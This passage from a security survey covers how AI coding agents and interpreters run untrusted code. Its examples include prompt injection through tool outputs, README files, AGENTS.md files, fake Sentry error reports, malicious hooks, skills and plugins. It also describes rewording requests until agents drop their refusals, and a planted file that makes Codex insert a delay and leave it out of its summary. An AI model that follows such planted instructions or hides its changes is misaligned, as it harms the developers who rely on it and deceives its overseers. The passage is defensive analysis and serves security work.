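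Such refusals are fairly common. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the weights-only loader would refuse. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times a month. Some library developers have responded by turning the restriction off for all their users. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, did this because flair's models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. Anyone who loads a model through flair therefore loses PyTorch's default protection, possibly without knowing it.

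PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library from the library's source code:

1. The engineer specifies which class of model the file should contain.
2. PickleBall reads the definition of that class without running it. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and looks up the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.
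3. It repeats this for each new type until there are none left.
4. It produces one list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that a file may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.
5. When a program loads a model, PickleBall blocks any call that is not on the shorter list. If the file imports an unlisted name, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object, which causes an error only if something tries to use it.

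The dummy objects let PickleBall load models that contain leftovers from training. An author may have saved details of the training method that aren't needed to use the model, and PickleBall doesn't have to reject the whole file because of them.

The researchers tested PickleBall on models from 16 libraries:

| Loader | Benign models loaded | Malicious models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 |
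| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |

The weights-only loader loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four, but failed on two models that the weights-only loader could load. PickleBall did worst with YOLO, loading only 19 of 63 models, mainly because YOLO files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names.

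PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create the lists for a library and added less than 3% to the average loading time. It isn't fully automatic yet, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

PickleBall's failure rate of 20.2% on benign models is almost as high as PickleScan's rate of false alarms, but the consequences are different. Unlike a scanner, whose alarms help only if somebody acts on them, a restricted loader stops the attack by itself. A mistaken refusal affects only people who wanted that particular model. For a firm that uses a few standard designs, a restricted loader will usually be the better first defence. The firm can then use a tool like DITTO to investigate the few models that the loader refuses.

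Restricted loaders may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how they work, despite a perfect score against 84 known files, one of them probably harmless. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no such attack. The loader can also have ordinary bugs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, a malicious file could corrupt memory in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, and potentially execute arbitrary code, even with the weights-only restriction on. Engineers who rely on the restriction should keep PyTorch up to date and still load strangers' models on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

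## Code that a language model writes and a tool runs

A scanner can't inspect a program that a model hasn't written yet. Defenders therefore have to look at what the model reads before writing the program and where the program runs.

### The interpreter loop

Suppose an employee uploads `survey.xlsx` and asks for the average satisfaction score. The application and the model might go through these steps:

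1. The application sends the model the question, the file's name and a description of the Python tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call that contains a short program:

   ```python
   import pandas as pd
   df = pd.read_excel("survey.xlsx")
   print(df["Satisfaction"].mean())
   ```

3. The application passes this text to a Python interpreter, which stops with an error because no column has exactly that name.
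4. The application adds the error message to the model's input.
5. The model writes a second program that prints the names of all the columns. The output includes "Satisfaction (1-5)".
6. The model corrects its first program, receives the result 3.8, and writes its answer.

Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, call this cycle "Think-Code-Execute-Observe". The employee asked one question, but the application ran three programs.

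The model read nothing from inside the workbook until step 5. If someone had typed an instruction into a column heading, the model would have read it then, and a filter that checks only the employee's message would have missed it. The third program might have carried out that instruction, and an employee who had read and approved the first program would have had no warning.

Untrusted text can enter the loop in several places:

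| Where the text enters | Who could have written it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The user, or the author of something the user pasted in | At the start |
| An uploaded file | Anyone who edited the file | When the application or a program displays part of it |
| A web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | When a tool fetches the page |
| A file in a code repository | Any contributor, or the author of an included package | When the agent opens it, or automatically if it is an instruction file |
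| A tool's output | Anyone who can put data into the service behind the tool | After the tool call |

Ba and colleagues argue that current defences focus on the user's message and neglect tool outputs and the stored conversation. This gap is serious because most of what an agent reads comes through its tools.

### Running the program inside the application

Early data-analysis frameworks often ran the model's Python with `exec` inside the application's process. The code could use data already in memory and return a chart directly, but it also had all the application's permissions, and an endless loop could freeze the application.

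In 2024, JFrog reported a flaw of this kind in Vanna, an open-source Python library for asking questions about a database in plain English. The public catalogue lists it as CVE-2024-5565. The route from input to consequence was short:

1. A user types a question, perhaps on a website that a company has built with Vanna.
2. The model turns the question into a database query, and Vanna runs the query.
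3. Vanna asks the model for Python code that will draw a chart of the results. This request includes the user's question.
4. Vanna runs the code with `exec`, in the same process as the rest of the library.

Charts were on by default. A user could put instructions in the question that made the model write some other program, and Vanna would run it with the application's permissions. On a public website, this allowed remote code execution by anyone who could ask a question.

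Vanna's maintainers responded with a hardening guide, in which they warn that the charting feature can produce arbitrary Python and tell developers who expose it to use a sandbox. The advice is right, but it protects only applications whose developers follow it. Other frameworks had similar flaws, and the LLMSmith study searched for them.

### Running the program somewhere else

The application can instead send the program to a separate environment and accept only its output, as in the ChatGPT containers that Park described. For the survey, the application would copy the workbook into that environment and receive the number 3.8. The application could also stop a program that ran for too long, but the developer would have to arrange to copy files in both directions and clear the environment between users.

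Running code in a separate process does not always isolate it from the user's environment. OpenInterpreter, a popular open-source agent, gives the model direct access to the user's terminal. The programs the model writes run outside the agent's own process but can reach the user's files, network and logged-in accounts. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often have similar access.

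Isolation also doesn't make a program's output safe. Even in a perfect sandbox, a program can print an instruction that a stranger wrote, and the application adds it to the model's input like any other output. A model that also has an email tool could then use that tool to follow the instruction outside the sandbox.

### How often models refuse: CIRCLE

A model might refuse to write a harmful program. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tests this for programs that use up a computer's processor time, memory or disk space. Its benchmark has 1,260 prompts. Sixty are "direct" requests, 20 for each resource. The other 1,200 are "indirect" and combine each of 60 more requests with each of 20 innocent-sounding introductions.

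Chua sent the prompts to seven models with their providers' own code interpreters, and GPT-4.1 sorted the results into six categories. The table gives three of them. In the other three, the model offered a safer alternative, asked a question, or wrote code that didn't do the task.

| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
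| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

These refusal rates are very low, but it isn't clear that they should have been much higher. One prompt was a request to create a million small data objects and report how much memory they use, which a programmer might legitimately want to know. Chua also kept the prompts within the interpreters' normal limits, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, so a completed task did no damage. A timeout may mean that a protection worked. Google documented a limit of 30 seconds per run, which probably explains many of the Gemini timeouts.

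A safer conclusion from Chua's tests than the one Chua draws is that the models rarely refused heavy computation, whether the prompts were direct or indirect, so developers need to set limits on the interpreter itself. Chua concludes that indirect prompts substantially weaken the models' defences, but the figures for o4-mini, the model that refused most often, suggest the opposite. It refused 7.4% of the indirect prompts and, judging by its overall refusal rate, at most one of the 60 direct ones.

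*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (May 2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, notes that Chua reported no measure of agreement between raters. That matters because the only judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models tested. The review describes results only for the original seven models, all of which are now old.

### Four ways to plant an instruction: CIBER

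Ba and colleagues' benchmark, CIBER, covers a wider range of harm. It takes 25 risky scenarios from RedCode, an existing collection, and delivers each through four types of attack. The researchers ran 57,000 tests on two agents: OpenInterpreter with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and OpenCodeInterpreter with three small open models trained for it. OpenCodeInterpreter checks programs for forbidden operations and runs them in a sandbox.

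To score a test, the researchers checked the test container for changes, for example by comparing files with earlier copies and listing the running processes. An attack counted as a success if the harmful action had taken place, whatever the model replied.

They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter, so that they could compare the two agents with the same model:

| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Success in all seven set-ups | GPT-3.5 in OpenInterpreter | GPT-3.5 in OpenCodeInterpreter |
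|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A forged conversation history | 73.3% | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Indirect prompt injection | A tool's output | 71.8% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's message | 59.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Backdoor | The developer's instructions, with a trigger word in the user's message | 20.3% | 28.5% | 38.0% |

OpenCodeInterpreter's extra protections reduced GPT-3.5's average score only from about 63% to 60%. They helped considerably against forged history, but the backdoor succeeded more often with them in place. Sandboxes may still be useful, because the score shows only whether a harmful action took place inside the container, and a sandbox is meant to limit what such an action can reach.

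The figures for indirect injection are not comparable between the agents. For OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with the attacker's just before execution, so the model could not refuse. For OpenInterpreter, they put the attacker's text in the tool's results, and the model still had to write the harmful program itself. Only the OpenInterpreter test measures whether a model will follow an instruction it finds in its tools' output.

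GPT-5-mini was the least vulnerable overall, with an average attack success rate of 48.0% and a refusal rate of 22.5%. GPT-4o was the most vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 69.3% and a refusal rate of 5.7%. Ba and colleagues suggest that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions more closely. GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to direct injection, but the newer GPT-5-mini was less vulnerable than either, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

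The agents refused obviously destructive operations more reliably than ones whose harm depends on context, such as reading a sensitive file. Rewording a request changed the average success rate by up to 14 percentage points, which is a reason not to rely on filters that look for suspicious code.

### Refusing one request and carrying out another

In July, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same RedCode scenarios in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* to test whether agents that refuse an unsafe request will carry it out when it is reworded. They first made each request directly, then reworded it. If the agent refused or failed, they used the result to revise the wording and tried again. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent's tool calls, program output or file changes showed that the unsafe action had happened.

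The study covers 12 combinations of research agents and models, plus two commercial products, Codex CLI with GPT-5.1 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Some requests contained code to run, while others described the action in words. The averages below for the 12 research combinations come from the study's individual results.

| Agent | Form of request | Refused when asked directly | Done when asked directly | Refused after rewording | Done after rewording |
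|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 research set-ups | Code | 34% | 44% | 4% | 74% |
| 12 research set-ups | Text | 52% | 28% | 10% | 54% |
| Codex CLI | Code | 17% | 80% | 2% | 97% |
| Codex CLI | Text | 14% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Code | Code | 28% | 70% | 8% | 92% |
| Claude Code | Text | 34% | 61% | 7% | 87% |

In the remaining cases, the agent didn't refuse but failed to do what was asked.

Ge and colleagues give different refusal rates for direct requests, 44.36% for code and 28.02% for text. These appear to be mislabelled, because they exactly match the average shares of direct requests that the 12 research set-ups carried out. The researchers subtract them from the success rates after rewording, which gives the increase in successful attacks, 29 points for code and 26 for text. They describe this increase as a gap between refusing and executing.

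The study's main point still holds after this correction. Rewording the requests eliminated most refusals, so a test that uses only one direct request and records the refusal will make an agent look safer than it is. However, the agents refused one version of a request and carried out another, rather than refusing and acting at the same time.

Much of the effect came from revising the text repeatedly. With GPT-4o in one research agent, the first rewording reduced refusals from 38% to 8% but barely changed the success rate, which rose from 60.4% to 61.1%. Further revisions raised it to 93.7%. Someone who plants a file on a stranger's computer usually can't watch how the agent reacts and revise the text, but they could practise on their own copy of the same product.

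The high rates for direct requests also call for caution. RedCode includes mild tasks, such as listing files and calculating tax, which an agent may have little reason to refuse. Some of the samples for commercial agents also seem to have been small. Claude Code's percentages for code are consistent with a sample of 53 requests, compared with 750 in the full set.

### Tests on newer models

All the models in these three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, but at least one demonstration has involved newer ones. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on Codex running GPT-5.5. The agents were asked to look for security flaws in a software project. According to The Hacker News (2026), text in the project's README, an ordinary introductory file, led the agent to run an attacker's program on the host computer with no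 warning or request for approval.

This proof of concept shows that the attack can work on these models, but not how often it would. It is still worrying, because people use such agents to examine code they don't yet trust. A reviewer who uses an agent to check a stranger's project should run it on a disposable machine.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a larger test by researchers at Concordia University. They took six issues (user reports of bugs or requests for changes) from two real Python projects and turned them into 696 malicious versions, and 79% of the attacks succeeded. Almost anyone can file an issue on a public project, so an attacker could try this without having permission to change the project's code.

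### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Many coding agents automatically read an instruction file in the folder where they start. Codex and Cursor both read `AGENTS.md`, which developers use to tell an agent, for example, how to test their project. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September Claude Code has also read this file when a folder lacks Claude Code's own instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`.

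On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attempted attack on a customer. An agent that started in the Downloads folder found an `AGENTS.md` file there and tried to install `function-color`, a malicious package from npm's public collection of JavaScript software. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before the package's code ran, and npm has since removed the package.

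Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever's researchers showed that a web page could save such a file without the user clicking anything. Their headline presents the web as the attackers' route, but they didn't establish that the file arrived that way.

In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. The firm also found that about half of its customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen points out, and its customers may not be typical. Even so, it takes almost no effort to guard against such attacks by starting agents in a project's own folder and checking any instruction file that someone else wrote.

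Researchers at NVIDIA demonstrated another way to plant the file. They assumed that an attacker already controlled a library the project used, and had that library write an `AGENTS.md` file while Codex was working. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this does not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. That's fair for the machine the library runs on, but the agent's change goes into the project's own source code, where it could remain after the developers remove the library.

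### Mistakes in llms.txt files

An `llms.txt` file is a short guide that a website publishes for AI agents, often with instructions for installing the company's software. Researchers at the firm Pandex found that companies' own files contained instructions to install packages that nobody had registered. Anyone could register those names and supply the code, so an attacker wouldn't have to plant any text.

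*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies and found 8,265 guide files. On 120 of the sites, or about 2%, one of these files pointed to unregistered packages or web addresses. Some companies had misspelled a package's name, and others had renamed or abandoned the package without updating the instructions. Sources differ on the number of individual mistakes. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) gives 227 install commands, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 237 references.

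As a demonstration, the researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. According to Tom's Hardware, the first response arrived after four minutes, and agents at Fortune 500 companies were among those that ran the code. The researchers also found one case in which someone had already used the trick with real malware.

A filter for prompt injection would probably not help, because the instructions are genuine and contain nothing suspicious. The company that publishes the instructions can check that it owns every name in them. A firm that uses agents can limit them to packages its staff have approved, which would also have stopped the installation of `function-color`.

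### Agentjacking: fake error reports

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that begins with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry contains an address where visitors' browsers send these reports. The address is public by design, so anyone can send a false report to it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, a developer then asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, and the false report looks like Sentry's own guidance. The agent runs the attacker's code with all the developer's privileges. Tenet named the attack "agentjacking".

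Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on false errors. It describes this as controlled testing, but also reports that agents ran its code at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Researchers were behind this code, as they were with the Pandex packages. The 2,388 organisations are best treated as possible targets, since an attack also requires a developer to ask an agent to deal with the errors.

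Telling the agent to be careful may not be enough. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it, and that firewalls and security software on the developers' machines missed the attack. Tenet's explanation is that every step is authorised, since the developer asked for the errors and the agent had permission to read them and to run commands. It would be safer to let the agent read error reports and propose a fix in an environment without the developer's credentials, and have the developer review the fix before running it anywhere else.

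## Plugins, tool servers and settings files that start programs

An application built around a language model also starts programs that the model neither wrote nor requested, using commands in the application's settings files and in plugins that users install. Making the model more cautious gives little protection against these programs, because many of them start before the model receives any input.

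### How an application starts an MCP server

A local MCP server is an ordinary program, so the application has to know which program to start. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has this harmless example. The server offers a linter, a tool that checks source code for likely mistakes:

```yaml
mcp-servers:
  plugin-linter:
    command: node
    args: ["${PLUGIN_ROOT}/tools/serve.js"]
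    tools: ["*"]
```

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `plugin-linter` | A label for the server |
| `command` | The program to start, here Node.js, which runs JavaScript |
| `args` | What to pass to that program, here a script inside the plugin's folder |
| `tools` | Which of the server's tools the agent may use, here all of them |

The application replaces `${PLUGIN_ROOT}` with the plugin folder's path and starts Node.js with the script, as if the user had typed the command. The script is already running when the application requests its list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's input.

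The `tools` entry limits what the model can request, but it doesn't restrict the script, which can do whatever the user can do even if the model never calls it. The `command` entry can name any program on the computer, and the application has to start that program to check whether it is a working MCP server. If it isn't, the connection fails, but the program has already run.

Plugins for Copilot CLI can also include language servers, which help an agent navigate source code. Their settings contain a command or a shell script, which a reviewer who checks only the MCP settings would miss.

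### Commands that run at set events

A hook is a command that the application runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session or the end of a file edit. This one, in the format that Claude Code uses, keeps a log of when sessions begin:

```json
"hooks": {
  "SessionStart": [
    { "hooks": [ { "type": "command", "command": "date >> sessions.log" } ] }
  ]
}
```

When the `SessionStart` event occurs, the application sends the text after the second `"command"` to the computer's command line. There, `date` produces the current date and time, and `>> sessions.log` adds them to the end of a file. This happens in every session without a tool call, and most users would never notice this command or a different one in its place.

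Researchers at PromptArmor publicly demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that involved a malicious hook (Red Hat, 2026). But hooks can also help defenders, because they can run a check before the agent acts. Tencent (2026) built a plugin called Atuin that does this to catch cases where coding agents choose risky software packages. Banning every hook would remove such checks, so it makes more sense for a firm to control who can add one.

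### Skills that contain scripts

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. A harmless one might look like this:

```
expense-report/
├── SKILL.md
└── scripts/
    └── totals.py
```

`SKILL.md` could contain a one-line description of the skill, followed by an instruction to run `totals.py` on the user's spreadsheet and put the results in a table. The application shows the model the description. If an employee asks for an expense report, the model reads the rest of the file and uses its command-line tool to run the script.

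The model can influence whether a skill's script runs, but not whether a hook runs. It usually has no reason to read the script before running it. A human can review the script beforehand because its author wrote it in advance.

Even a careful review of a skill may not cover everything it will run. The security company Snyk audited a skill called `wp-plugin-review` in March 2026. According to skills.sh's *wp-plugin-review* (2026), the skill's setup script downloads and runs the installer for Composer, a common tool for PHP programmers. Composer is legitimate software, and nothing in the finding suggests that the skill's author meant harm. But anyone who approves the skill also approves whatever the installer's web address supplies in future.

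Skills that run commands are common. The company Mobb.ai audited 22,511 skills and found signs of command execution in 27% of them, or about 6,100, according to ThreatCluster's *Prnewswire Security Audit Reveals Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Agents*. That figure comes from a press release. It measures the ability to run commands, which many of these skills presumably need for their task.

A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and servers. Red Hat points out that a single click to install one can lead to a skill calling a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed only to the installation, but every part of the plugin runs with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

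### Why permission to edit these files is permission to run code

If a developer lets an agent edit files without approval but requires approval for every command, the agent can still add a hook to a settings file. The application then runs the hook's command at the start of the next session without the developer's approval. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes can therefore bypass the approval step.

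Many files that have nothing to do with AI can also start programs. A terminal runs the commands in its startup file each time it opens, and tools for building software run commands from their own settings. Because of this risk, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code in June to ask before it writes to shell startup files, git's settings and several build tools' settings, even when the user has told it to accept edits automatically. It skips the question only in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

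This is a sensible change, but it relies on a list of protected files, so Anthropic's developers have to think of every program that reads commands from a file. They also can't protect source code, because a coding agent's main job is to edit it, and the developer using the agent will eventually run that code. But developers expect changes to source code and often review them, while few would think to check their terminal's startup file for a new line.

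### Projects that bring their own settings

Teams often keep an agent's settings in the project's folder so that everyone working on the project gets the same tools. This means that anyone who can change the project, including a stranger who wrote it, can decide which programs start on other people's computers.

Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, had a flaw of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) explains that Codex loaded two settings files from the project's folder without asking and that commands in them ran immediately, so a developer only had to start Codex inside a malicious project to be attacked. GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score is calculated as if the victim did nothing, which seems slightly too harsh because somebody has to download the project and start Codex there, although developers do this routinely.

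Published advice conflicts on whether this flaw affects version 0.23.0. GitLab's entry lists all versions up to and including 0.23.0 as affected and states that no solution exists. BeyondMachines' *Command injection flaw in OpenAI Codex CLI enables silent remote code execution* tells users to update to 0.23.0 or later. Neither source lists later versions as affected. BeyondMachines credits Isabel Mill and Oded Vanunu of Check Point Research with discovering the flaw.

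Anthropic fixed two problems in Claude Code on 5 March 2026, according to the *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). On its first run, Claude Code had silently enabled every MCP server in a project's `.mcp.json` file. It had also loaded skills from folders that developers had told git to ignore, such as `node_modules`, which holds packages downloaded from the internet. A developer who had read every file the team wrote could therefore still have loaded a skill from a downloaded package.

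A project can be dangerous even if the agent ignores the project's AI settings. A team from Compass Security found that a malicious folder could make Codex run code when a user opened the folder, because Codex didn't properly clean the text it passed to git. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI received the report on 2 June and had issued a fix by the time the advisory came out 100 days later. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.136 Security Hardening* (2026) describes another fix, which OpenAI released on 1 June, for the way Codex runs git with a project's own settings.

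One way to reduce the risk is to let a project's settings tighten the user's restrictions but never loosen them. Copilot CLI does this for some settings. A project that the user trusts can add entries to the lists of forbidden MCP servers, skills and web addresses, according to the release notes in *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. A project cannot turn on automatic updates for a plugin marketplace, according to GitHub's documentation, but its settings can still control whether a plugin is active.

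### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where to download each plugin. The catalogue's owner can pin a plugin to a commit hash, the same kind of identifier that Hugging Face users can put in a loading command. GitHub recommends this for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", that is, to later changes by whoever controls the repository. A firm should be able to review one version of a plugin, pin it, and know that its employees will run only that version.

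On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report the reviewed version. Constantin notes that one extra line of code would fix this by comparing the code on disk with the pin and stopping if they differ.

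The attacker needs control of the repository, which is a real obstacle. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen account and a repository that has changed hands as ways this could happen. Pinning is meant to protect against these same situations. AIR had previously reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents were using.

The vendors responded quite differently:

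| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported when AIR published; Digital Matters found none in the release notes on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product for most users |

AIR had told all four vendors about the flaw in June. By 18 September none of them had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE identifier, according to Digital Matters. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as dropped connections and scrolling. Anthropic was the fastest of the four to protect users who update automatically, but a firm that updates only to fix listed vulnerabilities would have had no reason to install that version.

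Some of AIR's claims are too strong. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier report on hijacked skills. Its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" counts vulnerable agents, not known victims. AIR also calls the attack "zero-click" because a victim only needs to have the plugin installed, but this presumably depends on the agent fetching the plugin again automatically. Copilot CLI does so at the start of a session for plugins from its built-in marketplace, but for other marketplaces only if the user or the firm has turned on automatic updates.

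AIR is right that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's computer interprets the pin. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace were unaffected. Both statements could be true if its marketplace keeps its own copies of plugins, because the original repositories would then no longer control them. A firm can also keep its own copies of the few plugins it uses.

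### AutoJack

Plugin4Shell relies on the victim choosing to install something, whereas AutoJack let a web page start a program on a developer's computer when an agent visited the page. Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack in June 2026. Its researchers found the problem in AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft Research prototype for building and trying out agents.

AutoGen Studio runs a small web service on the developer's computer. A development version of this service could start local MCP servers on request. Its security rested on three assumptions, all of which failed:

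- **Requests from the same computer are trustworthy.** The service accepted only local connections, which keeps out an ordinary web page in a person's browser. But an agent with a browsing tool also runs on that computer, and it opens pages that strangers wrote.
- **Another part of the program checks who is asking.** The login system skipped requests about MCP servers because its developers expected the code for those requests to do its own check. That code had no check, so turning on a login for AutoGen Studio did not help.
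- **A request to start an MCP server will be for an MCP server.** The service ran whatever command the request contained.

Together, these weaknesses let the page run a program with the developer's permissions, though none would have been enough by itself. If the login check had worked, for instance, the page would have had no valid credentials. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent asked to summarise a page opened the Windows calculator.

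AutoJack differs from prompt injection because the page's own code makes the request, so the model doesn't have to follow any malicious instructions. An attacker might still use prompt injection to steer the agent to the page. Microsoft therefore warns that its filter for malicious prompts might catch that step but can't intercept the request.

Few people were at risk. Microsoft's researchers found that the current published package, version 0.4.2.2, did not contain the vulnerable service, and they conclude that only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source were exposed. OffSeq's *AutoJack*, however, lists two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, as vulnerable. Python's installer normally skips pre-releases, so most users should have been safe either way, but anyone who deliberately installed one should replace it.

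The maintainers fixed this by requiring the normal login for requests about MCP servers, and the service no longer takes the command from the connection that starts the server. Microsoft also advises developers of similar tools to allowlist the programs that may start as MCP servers, and to require a login even for services that only the local computer can reach. Many developer tools instead treat a local connection as proof that the user is present, which was a fairly good assumption until people began running agents with browsers on the same machine.

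### Is the user responsible?

Developers of these applications often argue that starting programs is intended behaviour. Anthropic gave this answer when Ox Security criticised the way MCP clients launch local servers. The *Ox Security Report* by flyingpenguin collects similar replies. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, replied that the local connection method starts a process "by design". LangChain, a framework for building agents, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. Google acknowledged a known issue in Gemini CLI but planned no near-term fix. The makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, pointed out that the user has to accept any change to the MCP settings file.

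The argument is sound when users write their own settings. Someone who types a command into a settings file wants the application to run it, so running it is no more a vulnerability than a terminal running the commands its user types.

The "by design" defense is much weaker when somebody else supplied the command. In the Codex flaw the command came with a downloaded project, and in AutoJack it came from a web page. The software never showed users the command, so they had no chance to decide whether to run it. Microsoft's response to AutoJack also suggests that "by design" is a poor reason to leave such a problem unfixed. AutoGen Studio can still start MCP servers, but a stranger can no longer use a web page to choose which ones it starts.

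Cursor's reply is the most convincing of the four because it at least describes a point where the user can refuse. LangChain's is reasonable in principle but leaves the work to many application developers.

Phoenix Security describes a related disagreement about Claude Code, in which Anthropic compared the product's settings to `credential.helper`, a git setting that also contains a command to run. Phoenix Security replied that the git setting has led to seven CVEs since 2020, and that git has since gained protections that Claude Code lacks. This is a good reply, because git's maintainers evidently didn't regard every misuse of such settings as the user's problem, even though developers have lived with them for a long time.

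### What the proposed remedies can and can't do

The main remedies work against different attackers:

| Situation | Signed package | Verified pin | Trust prompt for a project | Marketplace review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin's author was malicious from the start | No help | No help | No help | May catch it |
| An attacker takes over the repository after a review | Helps if the attacker lacks the signing key | Helps | No help | Helps only if somebody reviews each update |
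| A project brings malicious settings | No help | No help | Helps if the user refuses | No help |
| A web page reaches a local service | No help | No help | No help | No help |

**Signed packages.** A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is harmless. Its protection also depends on what the author signs. Molecule AI, which makes a platform for agents, plans to have plugin authors sign each tool's name, description and input format, and to reject a connection if these have changed. This would stop an attacker from quietly rewriting a description to mislead the model. But the signed items don't include the program behind the tool, so the program could apparently change while the signature remained valid.

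**Verified pinning** is probably the most worthwhile of the four now that two vendors have shown how little work it takes to add the missing check. Somebody still has to read the pinned version, as with a pinned model. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, found that users who stay on an old version of Codex itself keep its security flaws, often with no CVE or advisory to warn them. Firms should therefore delay plugin updates but promptly update the agent that runs the plugins.

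**Workspace trust prompts** ask whether the user trusts a project before the application uses its settings. That question is hard to answer for someone who opened the project to find out what's in it. The prompt would be more useful if it listed the commands that would run and appeared again whenever they changed. It also needs someone to answer it, and Phoenix Security reports that Claude Code intentionally skips it in non-interactive mode, which people use for automated jobs. Those jobs often process code submitted by outsiders, so refusing the project's settings would be a safer default than accepting them.

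**Marketplace review** is the only remedy in the table that might catch a plugin whose author was malicious from the start, but automated reviews seem easy to fool. In June 2026, Trail of Bits showed that it could defeat every major skill scanner in under an hour, according to Pixee's *The Week Writing Code and Finding Bugs Both Got Cheap*. AIR has also reported planting a malicious skill that spread until it controlled more than 26,000 agents, so a skill's popularity doesn't show that it is safe.

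An organisation can choose its plugins itself instead of relying on the public marketplaces' reviews. Copilot CLI lets administrators set which plugins and marketplaces are active, and employees can't override those entries on their own machines. Reading every plugin's scripts, hooks and server settings is manageable for a team that needs five plugins, but unrealistic if developers keep installing new ones as they find them.

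## Testing whether an application runs code

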